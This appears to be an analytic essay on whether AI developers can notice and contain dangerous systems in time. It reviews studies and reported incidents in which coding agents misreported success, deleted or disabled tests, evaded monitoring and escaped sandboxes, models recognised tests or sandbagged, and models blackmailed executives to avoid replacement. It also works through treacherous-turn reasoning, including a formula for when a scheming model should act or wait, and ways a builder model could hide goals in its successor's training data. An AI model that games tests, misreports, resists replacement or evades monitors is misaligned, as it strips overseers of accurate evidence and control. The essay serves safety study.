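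Current AI agents do sometimes deceive users and evade monitoring, often clumsily. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI to write software. In about 2% of them the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Others wrote in their reasoning that they should not disable a test, then disabled it without saying so. These cases support the reply, since the evidence was in the transcripts. But the study could count only the deception it detected, and the agents were covering up unfinished work, so the results are weak evidence of how well a system with longer-term aims would hide those aims.

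Slips can change developers' minds about risk. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document released with the model), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Slips do not always have this effect. OpenAI, for example, missed warnings before the July breach.

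### Models that recognise tests

Language models have acquired the ability to recognise when they are being tested, called evaluation awareness, without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately built a similar ability into diesel cars that the company sold for several years. The cars' software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

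The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which researchers showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. The models also mistook some real use for tests, so some of their apparent awareness is just a tendency to label transcripts as tests.

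Models soon began to recognise when they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate of this evaluation awareness at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models with more reinforcement learning. Some models speculated about what the grader wanted and searched for files with names like "grader.py". The problem extends beyond American laboratories. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, voiced suspicion of tests more often than any other recent Claude model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that this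 makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models respected warnings they came across during a task less often in tests than at similar moments in real use. One might expect the reverse, since the models suspected a test more often when they were in one. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they wrote that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones, and all six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

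The difference seems to depend on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads), presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent that it was in an evaluation, its performance didn't change significantly, but telling it the right purpose substantially improved its performance and telling it the wrong one substantially reduced it. The sample is small, and the test cases only approximately match real ones.

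An experiment on Anthropic's models points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. It is also compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added sentence revealed both that there was a test and roughly what it measured.

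If awareness changes behaviour, a test measures a mixture:

measured rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

If models misbehave in 7% of test runs when they recognise the test and 34% when they don't, as in peralice's figures, a model that recognised a fifth of its tests would misbehave in about 29% of them, and one that recognised nine-tenths would misbehave in about 10%. The developer would see what looked like a large improvement, even though both models misbehaved at the same rate when they thought nobody was testing them.

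Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These results leave open whether developers can recognise a dangerous stage, because the models may have learned either to respect boundaries or that a sandbox this easy to escape is probably a test.

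Evaluation awareness can also hide a model's abilities. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that models could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on tests of dangerous capabilities, for instance to improve their chances of release or reduce monitoring. Developers might then not add the safeguards that a high score would trigger.

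### Making tests harder to spot

Developers are trying to measure how models behave in real use as well as in tests, because a model may behave differently when tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and AI auditors that search for ways to make a model misbehave. The auditors can change a task, observe the response and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost data without telling the user.

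*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI also tests new models by replaying real work. Researchers take conversations from real use, remove identifying details and let the new model continue them. A second model imitates the responses of any software the new model tries to use. Using real conversations avoids the implausible companies and planted secrets that give many tests away, but an inconsistent imitation can still reveal the simulation. OpenAI acknowledges that settings that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

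Fixed tests still have some value. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so developers could use the scores to rank the models even though the scores were poor estimates of how often each would fail. A ranking is enough for choosing which version to release, but developers need more than that to decide whether any version is safe to give more access.

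Monitoring a system in real use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but the evidence comes late. This matters little for car emissions, because a car does only a little more damage while its exhaust is measured and can then be taken off the road. But an AI system waiting for a real chance to seize power would misbehave only when that chance arrived, and developers might then be unable to shut it down.

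### Measurements that depend on how one counts

Cheating can make even a simple measure of ability ambiguous. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it obtained three incompatible time horizons, depending on how it scored the model's cheating, and considered the figures not robust. An invented example shows why the scoring matters so much. A model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each length:

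| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 64 hours | 3 | 9 | 8 |

The model's success rate falls to 50% at tasks of about 10 hours if cheating counts as failure, and at about 22 hours if testers leave out the attempts that involved cheating. If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 60% at 64 hours, so the 50% point lies beyond the longest task.

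An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about takeover has reason to count at least some of it as success, because a system that gets a result by breaking the rules can still get that result. For recognising a dangerous stage, the fact that the model cheated may matter more than the horizon, and a single horizon doesn't show it. The counts of remaining doublings in the previous section would also change with the scoring rule.

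Developers' own thresholds also leave room for judgement. Anthropic has a threshold for models that double the speed of its AI research, and concluded in its system card that Mythos 5.2 fell short. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside the company, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, which includes the threshold of 2. METR's estimate was for an internal model only slightly more advanced than Mythos 5.2.

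The day after the release, Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold after all, because its policy also covers acceleration that it expects from future models. It also warned investors that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Faster AI research would shorten the later stages, so it is important to notice an acceleration early. Under a more cautious rule, the threshold would count as crossed when the top of the interval reached it, though this would cause some false alarms.

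### A review of the evidence for loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., October 2026) assessed the quality of the experimental evidence on eight properties that earlier writers had considered necessary for a power-seeking system to escape control. It rated 19 studies, some of them on more than one property, which gave 25 ratings.

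Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study's test measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They rated each criterion "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. If any rating was "insufficient", they classed the study's evidence as speculative. Otherwise, if most ratings were "proceed with caution", they classed the property as weakly plausible or implausible, depending on whether the evidence was for or against it. If most were "reasonable", they classed it as highly plausible or implausible. They then combined the studies of each property into one verdict, and checked how the verdicts would change if the rater were stricter or more generous.

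| Property | Ratings for / against | Verdict | Strict rater | Generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that happened to fit the training) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
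| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

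"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that a property is present. In most of the studies, researchers found what they were looking for, but in artificial settings. One is the blackmail experiment described earlier, and Uuk and colleagues accept that its models might have been playing a role or solving a puzzle. They also cite a comparison between research on scheming and the ape-language studies of the 1970s, whose researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. Uuk and colleagues selected studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, so the evidence from a fuller collection might look weaker.

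Uuk and colleagues' verdict on situational awareness seems to conflict with the evidence that models recognise tests. This is partly because their evidence is older, as they searched for studies only up to August 2025 and covered models up to the middle of that year. The strongest study in their collection found that those models failed tasks requiring awareness of their situation. Situational awareness is also broader than recognising tests, since it includes a model's knowledge of its own inner workings.

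The 2025 study of 1,000 transcripts was rated as speculative because models may have memorised public benchmarks instead of working out their situation. This is a fair criticism of the study as evidence of self-knowledge. It matters less to a developer, because the test is spoiled whether the model remembers it or works out that it is being tested. However, a model that relied on memory should fail to recognise a new, private test.

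No study scored well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, and there may never be a study of the most dangerous properties that does. Researchers could show conclusively that a system would seize power only by giving it a real opportunity to do so. A government that waited for "highly plausible" evidence of this could wait until it was too late. If premise 3 means recognition beyond reasonable doubt, it is probably false for these properties. It is more likely to be true if people are willing to act on warning signs that might be mistaken.

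### Reading the model instead of its answers

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network represents internally, regardless of what it writes. In one common method, they run a model on examples already sorted into two groups, such as tests and ordinary conversations, and record its internal activity. They look for a pattern that appears in only one group, then check for it as the model processes new transcripts. They can also suppress or strengthen the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

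Examining a model's internal activity can show that it recognises a test even when its text doesn't mention it. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports that Anthropic found internal signs of evaluation awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, including some in which the model wrote nothing about being tested. Anthropic later refined the method. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and an AI judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of the test to a particular choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for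 Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These readings help show whether the low rates of leaving the sandbox reflect a real improvement or models recognising that they are being tested. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness scores, yet Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. If recognising tests were the main reason for the low rates, the two models should have behaved more alike. The comparison is rough because the awareness scores come from a different set of tests, but it provides some evidence, which behaviour alone could not, that at least part of the improvement is real.

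The readings do not show what the models would have done had they believed the situation was real. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Hsu and Arnesen's results show why the direction cannot be assumed. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when models' evaluation awareness was removed and rarer when it was added. This is the kind of measurement cheema wants. Anthropic could suppress the internal pattern for "this is a test" in Mythos 5.2 and run the sandbox scenarios again. The improvement would look genuine if the escape rate stayed near 3%, whereas a rise to 20% would mean the model had mostly been responding to the test.

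Detecting a hidden plan is harder than detecting awareness of a test, because researchers can assemble thousands of transcripts that they know to be tests, but nobody has a collection of real treacherous systems to study. Researchers have to practise on models in which they planted a goal themselves, and a goal that arose in ordinary training might look different inside the network.

Another problem is that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when hidden plans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of transcripts containing a hidden plan and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one transcript in a thousand contained such a plan, only about 9% of the flags would be correct. Investigators would need some other way to check the flags, and might start ignoring the detector after a few dozen false alarms.

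Even a perfect reading of a model's present state would not show developers everything it might do later. Uuk and colleagues compare such a reading to understanding exactly how a virus works, which is not enough to predict how it will spread through a population. Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing system is the extreme case. Researchers might correctly read its goal as "make the sponsor happy" and find no plan to do anything objectionable, because the system would not form one until it had the means to carry it out.

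## Whether safeguards that work on weaker systems hold for stronger ones

A developer could notice a dangerous condition in time, block it and test the safeguard thoroughly, yet still lose control years later because the safeguard works only on systems too weak to get around it. Premise 6 of the stages argument rules this out by assuming that the safeguard still works when systems become far more capable. But developers can test safeguards only on existing systems, so the premise depends on extrapolating from those tests to systems that don't exist yet.

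### Before and After

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case against assuming that safeguards that work on weaker AI will hold for stronger AI. They divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, so developers can look for the cause of a failure and try again. After, a misaligned system that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so developers would have no chance to correct the failure. Developers can test safeguards only Before, but the safeguards have to work After, on the first try. The same argument applies to a takeover that kills nobody, since that would also be irreversible.

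The book's online supplement gives the example of someone who is considering making a colleague, Bob, the dictator of their country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave perfectly in the trial, but he would gain little by abusing his mock power, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the job. As real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament. The trial never gave him that option, so it is weak evidence of whether he would use it.

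The testers could try to fool Bob into thinking he already commanded the army. Similarly, developers could simulate an opportunity for takeover, or read a model's internal states and predict how it would respond to a real opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the system thinks, and that nobody can test this theory on a real opportunity for takeover. The system's thinking may also change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent.

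Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions beforehand. A space agency that loses a lander can at least pay for another. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, also considers schemes that seem to give developers extra tries, such as detecting misalignment early and switching the system off before it can escape, but he points out that the scheme itself would have to work the first time it mattered. He is torn, because he suspects such schemes should still add at least some robustness. That depends on whether they fail independently, as it does with other layers of safeguards.

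### Why gradual progress might not close the gap

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish too sharply between weaker and stronger AI systems. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he argues that AI has improved continuously, so developers will have more than one chance to get safety right. Yudkowsky replied in the comments: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

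Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but at some point the general becomes able to seize power. Tests of his loyalty before that point do not reliably predict what he will do after it.

Carlsmith compares seizing power with an AI's best alternative, which shows how a gradual rise in ability could abruptly change the AI's behaviour. In his first example, an attempt makes sense only if its chance of success exceeds 70%, so a system with a 10% chance and one with a 69% chance would both cooperate. This is the logic of the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is capable enough to try to seize power.

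One commenter on Barak's post described a way to get evidence sooner, using a hypothetical system whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day. The system will try once it believes its chance is 23%. Its developers trick it into overestimating by five points, so it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If they stop it, they have a genuine attempt to study, but they have run an 18% risk of losing control for good. Three such experiments would carry a risk of about 45%. A more convincing deception would be much safer, because the system would try while its real chance was still tiny, but developers would have to deceive a system that was getting better at recognising tests.

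### Barak's sequence of models

Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where it is. Barak says that experience with AI so far does not support this picture. He expects a sequence of deployed models, each somewhat more capable than the last. Developers would then have to generalise only from the first *n* models to the next one, not from a chatbot to a superintelligence in one step.

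Barak's version of the mock-dictator example has many Bobs. Early ones do an intern's work, and later ones manage teams, run a town and then a province. For the danger to stay hidden, every Bob would have to conceal his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. If training fails to remove a model's tendency to act covertly for its own ends, he expects that tendency to change gradually from one model to the next. It would then cause visible harm well before any model could take over, because a system can do a lot of damage with much less power than a takeover requires.

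He also objects to treating takeover as a single event and AI as a single agent. AI will probably become skilled at hacking and at biology at different times. Many companies will make models, and each model will have many copies, so even if most misaligned copies correctly waited, some would act too early and get caught. Defenders would also have their own AI. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk*, adds that no particular level of intelligence makes a system capable of taking over, because that also depends on how people and other AI systems respond. Good defences could therefore postpone the start of After.

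Barak, who helped write the study of anti-scheming training described earlier, does not think AI will be safe by default. He expects current alignment methods to stop working at some point. But he claims that if developers fail, they will fail many times, with growing consequences, before a failure becomes irreversible.

His argument relies partly on the time between models, and that time has shrunk. He assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples each year. At the four-month doubling time reported in 2026, it grows eightfold a year, so developers have less time to learn from each failure.

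Events in 2026 fit his prediction fairly well. In the comments on his post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he did not expect an AI system to scheme against its developer, take over the developer's data centre or win its leaders' trust, and then do further mischief before anyone caught it. He said that several such incidents would give people chances to learn how to control systems that powerful. The July breach of Hugging Face was a large and visible failure well short of takeover. But the agents seem to have been pursuing a better test score, and did not try to take control of OpenAI. Their impatience is therefore weak evidence of how a system with longer-term aims would behave.

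### Whether a model would wait for its successors

Barak doubts that a misaligned model would sacrifice its own chances for the sake of later models. He argues that to stay hidden, it would have to care only about taking over the world, identify with future models, and wait for a successor several generations later to act. He thinks a model that already controlled a fair-sized company would use the company for its own goals.

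One can write the choice as a comparison. A model should misbehave now if

g > q × V

where g is what it gains now, q is the chance that its misbehaviour exposes the plan, and V is the value it places on a later takeover that exposure would prevent. Let g = 5, q = 20% and V = 50. The expected loss is 10, so the model waits. If the company will replace the model within months and the model does not care what its successors achieve, V is close to zero and it acts at once. Developers would then see the kind of early failure that Barak expects.

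Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked Barak whether his view would change if all scheming models were perfectly allied, so that each was indifferent between taking over and letting a later model take over. V would then stay high even for a model about to be replaced.

Greenblatt also described a case in which studying early schemers would not be enough. In this case, schemers can reliably hide above some level of ability, X, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can study schemers below X, but their safeguards have to work up to Y, and schemers clumsy enough to get caught may differ from the others in important ways. Just below X, researchers would often be unable to tell whether a new method had removed the scheming or only made the model slightly better at hiding it.

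Greenblatt broadly agrees with Barak that researchers will probably be able to study the problem in advance, but thinks this could easily go badly, especially if AI research speeds up. In a brief reply, Barak accepts that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study. He still expects useful results, though one might be that the problems get worse with scale and nobody has a good solution. He does not say whether an alliance between models would change his view.

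There is little evidence on whether a model would ally with its successor. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, models threatened an executive to prevent a newer version from replacing them, which suggests they did not see it as an ally. However, the experimenters had given some of those models goals that the executive opposed. OpenAI's agents communicated with each other before and during the July breach, but they were working at the same time, so the breach does not show that a model would wait for a successor that does not exist yet.

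The discussion ended without agreement on what evidence would settle the matter. Barak had asked what results from current systems would change Yudkowsky's expectations. Another commenter said either of two results would change their own expectations, though probably not their overall view. The first was a failure rate near zero on safety tests within the models' abilities, and the second was a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards.

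Another commentator warned against trying to drive measured failures to zero, because the measurements will improve whether developers fix the underlying problem or only its visible signs. In this account, a company notices misbehaviour, does too little to understand it, and applies a patch that makes the model usable but leaves some misalignment that is harder to detect. Then it builds a more capable model and repeats the process. Responding to Barak's hope that each model will be better aligned than the last, Kokotajlo similarly argued that models could look better aligned while the kinds of misalignment that tests miss get worse.

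### What a clean record proves

Even a perfect score on a great many tests leaves room for failures. If a system fails with probability p each time, its chance of passing n independent tests is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For 10,000 tests, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. A system with no failures in 10,000 tests therefore has a failure rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. The true rate may be zero, but the tests alone cannot rule out a rate of 300 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

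This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one real situation in 100,000 gives the system an opportunity that it will always abuse, and it behaves well otherwise. If the developer picked 10,000 tests at random from real use, they would have about a 10% chance of including such an opportunity. If the developer wrote the tests and none included such an opportunity, the system would pass every time and then fail about ten times in a million uses.

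Before and After is the extreme version of this problem. No test can safely include a real opportunity to take over, so testing can't put an upper bound on the failure rate in that situation.

But engineers rarely rely on statistics alone. One commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody has tested it there. The two countries are alike in the ways that matter to most machines, and engineers know the exceptions, such as mains voltage. Developers do not know which differences between weak and strong systems matter to a safeguard. Adler contrasts this with nuclear engineering, in which scientists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction grows out of control.

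### Insufficient but not useless

Collier took Yudkowsky and Soares to mean that future AI will differ so much from current AI that current alignment work is irrelevant. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), replies that the work is relevant but insufficient. He imagines an asteroid that astronomers discover so late that engineers have time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything they had learned from earlier spacecraft would help, but it wouldn't give them a second attempt. Likewise, he says, aligning weaker systems gives people practice on easier goals, but no second attempt at the hard one. He finds it hard to judge whether the first truly dangerous system will closely resemble earlier models.

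The philosopher William MacAskill expects progress to speed up severalfold once AI does the research. He considers a takeover a serious risk but puts its probability at roughly 1% to 10%. He questions how anyone who claims only that present work is insufficient can be so confident. AI systems near human level will help with the work, and people may gain extra time by restraining misaligned systems or making deals with them. For a worldwide halt to be the only measure worth pursuing, all of this would have to make almost no difference. MacAskill prefers to combine many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

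Bensinger had already argued that extra time helps only as much as having ten years instead of one would have helped alchemists turn lead into gold. Their chances would have improved but remained very low, because they did not understand the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), adds that people can learn many useful things from current systems and still not learn nearly enough. Another commenter asked MacAskill how his small measures would add up to an AI system that doesn't kill everyone, or to decades of delay.

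These replies explain how the work could be insufficient, but they don't show that it must be. Collier makes this complaint about the whole book, which tries to prove that current methods will fail but, in her view, shows at most that they might. Partial safeguards would fail if aligning a superintelligence turned out to be extremely hard, but they could work if it were only moderately hard. Nobody knows how hard it is, so partial safeguards are worth having. This supports MacAskill's view that the work is valuable, but it doesn't establish premise 6, which requires the safeguards to be sufficient.

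### When AI systems build the next ones

MacAskill hopes that people can align a system slightly below human level, work with it to align one at human level, and then work with both to align the next. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Yudkowsky once overestimated how quickly AI would go from the level of a dull person to that of Einstein. Because progress is turning out to be slower than that, people may be able to use systems within that range for alignment research.

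Such a chain has to pass on the safeguards as well as the capabilities. A successor trained from scratch has new weights, so it does not automatically inherit anything that earlier training achieved. The table shows what can pass to it.

| Safeguard | What the successor can inherit | What could go wrong if AI does the building |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The filter | Text that the builder writes could restore the missing knowledge |
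| Training for honesty | The examples and the scoring method | The builder could reward answers that only look honest |
| Readable reasoning | Nothing, unless the new design also reasons in text | The builder could find a more efficient design that reasons internally |
| Limits on access | The rules and the software that enforces them | The builder needs broad access to do its work |
| Monitoring | Monitors tuned to the previous model | The new model may think in ways the monitors miss |

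Most of these failures could happen without bad intent, because the builder was pursuing speed or high scores. A misaligned builder could also cause them deliberately. One commenter suggested that such a builder might hide its goals in training data it produced for the next model, since models can pick up traits from another model's output even when the text seems unrelated to those traits.

In such a chain, an aligned system might accidentally build a misaligned successor, but a misaligned system has little reason to build an aligned one. Small risks at each step also add up, as in Omohundro's plan. People could go back to an earlier model if they discovered an error while they were still in control. But as another commenter pointed out, losing control even once would be permanent, regardless of how many earlier steps had succeeded.

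Bensinger doubts that the chain would start. He thinks an AI system not clever enough to notice that its goals differ from people's is probably not clever enough to solve alignment either. He assumes that these abilities go together, but models have often been excellent at one intellectual task and poor at another. His objection would be more serious if alignment required deep new theory than if it mostly required running many experiments.

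### Carry-over between models so far

By late 2026, the experiments by Chen and colleagues described earlier had provided some direct evidence on the first links of MacAskill's chain. Training methods that AI agents had developed on a small model also worked on somewhat larger ones, and a weaker model brought a more capable one close to the alignment score of the more capable model's released version. Both results concern failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and the differences in ability were modest compared with the gap between any current model and a superintelligence.

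Some safeguards have weakened from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The second problem was a step backwards in alignment, but OpenAI found it before release, as Barak would expect.

Signs of improvement can also be misleading. In late 2025 Barak cited Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a reason for cautious optimism, because Anthropic had called it both its most capable and its most aligned model. Kutasov and colleagues later found that the good behaviour Anthropic had trained into it for the blackmail tests carried over poorly to other situations, a pattern Kokotajlo had warned of. But Anthropic's researchers found the problem, published it and changed their methods while they could still correct it, which is how Barak expects progress to work.

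None of these cases shows a safeguard working on a much stronger system on the first try. Developers usually adjust their methods to each new model, find what still goes wrong and adjust them again, so the released model reflects many tries. They could learn more about premise 6 by choosing a safeguard in advance, applying it unchanged to the next model and recording whether it works.

Even that record would grow slowly, because each new model is only one trial of whether a safeguard carries over, however many tests the developer runs on it. If a safeguard held the first time for five new models in a row, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate per model was below about 45%. Ten in a row would lower that limit to about 26%, but all ten models would still come from Before.

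## Whether developers will act in time

Premise 5 of the stages argument is that people make the design choice that would block a dangerous condition. It can be false even if developers recognise the danger, know how to block it and have enough time to do so.

### Why a developer might decline a safeguard it believes in

A developer that adopts a safeguard has to use its own resources on it. After the July breach, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of models in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival with the same chips and no monitoring could do about a fifth more work. Preventing a takeover would benefit everyone, including rivals that had contributed nothing. One developer's safeguard may not prevent a takeover, however, if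 another developer builds the dangerous system.

Suppose eight developers could each build such a system, and each keeps a restriction with a probability of 95%. If they decide independently,

P(all eight keep it) = 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

If eight developers decide independently and each has a 95% chance of keeping the restriction, there is about a one in three chance that at least one drops it. For a 90% chance that all eight keep it, each would have to be about 98.7% reliable. In practice companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If all eight always made the same choice, the chance that they all kept the restriction would be 95%, but in the remaining 5% of cases they would all drop it.

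A developer's view of its rivals can decide the matter. Suppose a takeover happens unless all eight keep the restriction. One developer values preventing it at 100, on an arbitrary scale, and the restriction costs it 40. Its own restraint makes a difference only if the other seven also hold, so it should keep the restriction if

q⁷ × 100 > 40

where q is the chance that each rival keeps it. If q is 95%, the left side is about 70 and restraint is worth the cost. If q is 85%, the left side is about 32 and the developer drops the restriction, even though it still thinks the restriction works.

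This example exaggerates the problem in some ways, because a restriction also makes the developer's own model less dangerous, whatever rivals do, and an accident can be expensive for the company that causes it. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. According to thezvi, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in that practice. thezvi likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

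### How much time one developer can buy

If the leading developer withholds a dangerous capability, it delays that capability only until another developer has it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. By that estimate, a company that withheld a dangerous capability would have about three months before anyone could download a model with the same capability and remove its safeguards with further training.

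Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises an essay in which Amodei says that the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

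These lags are a rough upper limit on the extra time that one leader's restraint could provide. The actual time could be longer, because followers learn from the leader's products and publications and might also slow down if the leader stopped. It could also be much shorter, since the closest rival may be another private laboratory that is only weeks behind. Three months would be enough to rebuild a test environment, but probably not to develop a new kind of system such as Scientist AI.

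### What developers did in 2026

Several companies had to choose between safety and speed in 2026. The table shows what preceded each of the main decisions.

| Decision | Month | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if its safeguards are inadequate | February | No incident; this removed a precaution |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | August | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra had dangerous hacking skills |
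| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training for several weeks | August | Break-ins by its own models |
| Amodei calls for slower progress | September | The summer's incidents and faster AI research |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | September | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Poor results in internal tests, before release |
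| Six companies sign a White House accord | September | The summer's incidents |
| Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | November | No incident |

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy resembles the calculation above, in which restraint is worthwhile only if rivals cannot take advantage of it, and makes a pause least likely when competition is closest.

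OpenAI's decisions in August were partly reactive and partly precautionary. The two-week pause gave it time to strengthen research environments that its agents had already escaped from. As a precaution concerning a model that did not yet exist, OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting its main safety framework, so the dangerous ability had formed before the rules for handling it were ready.

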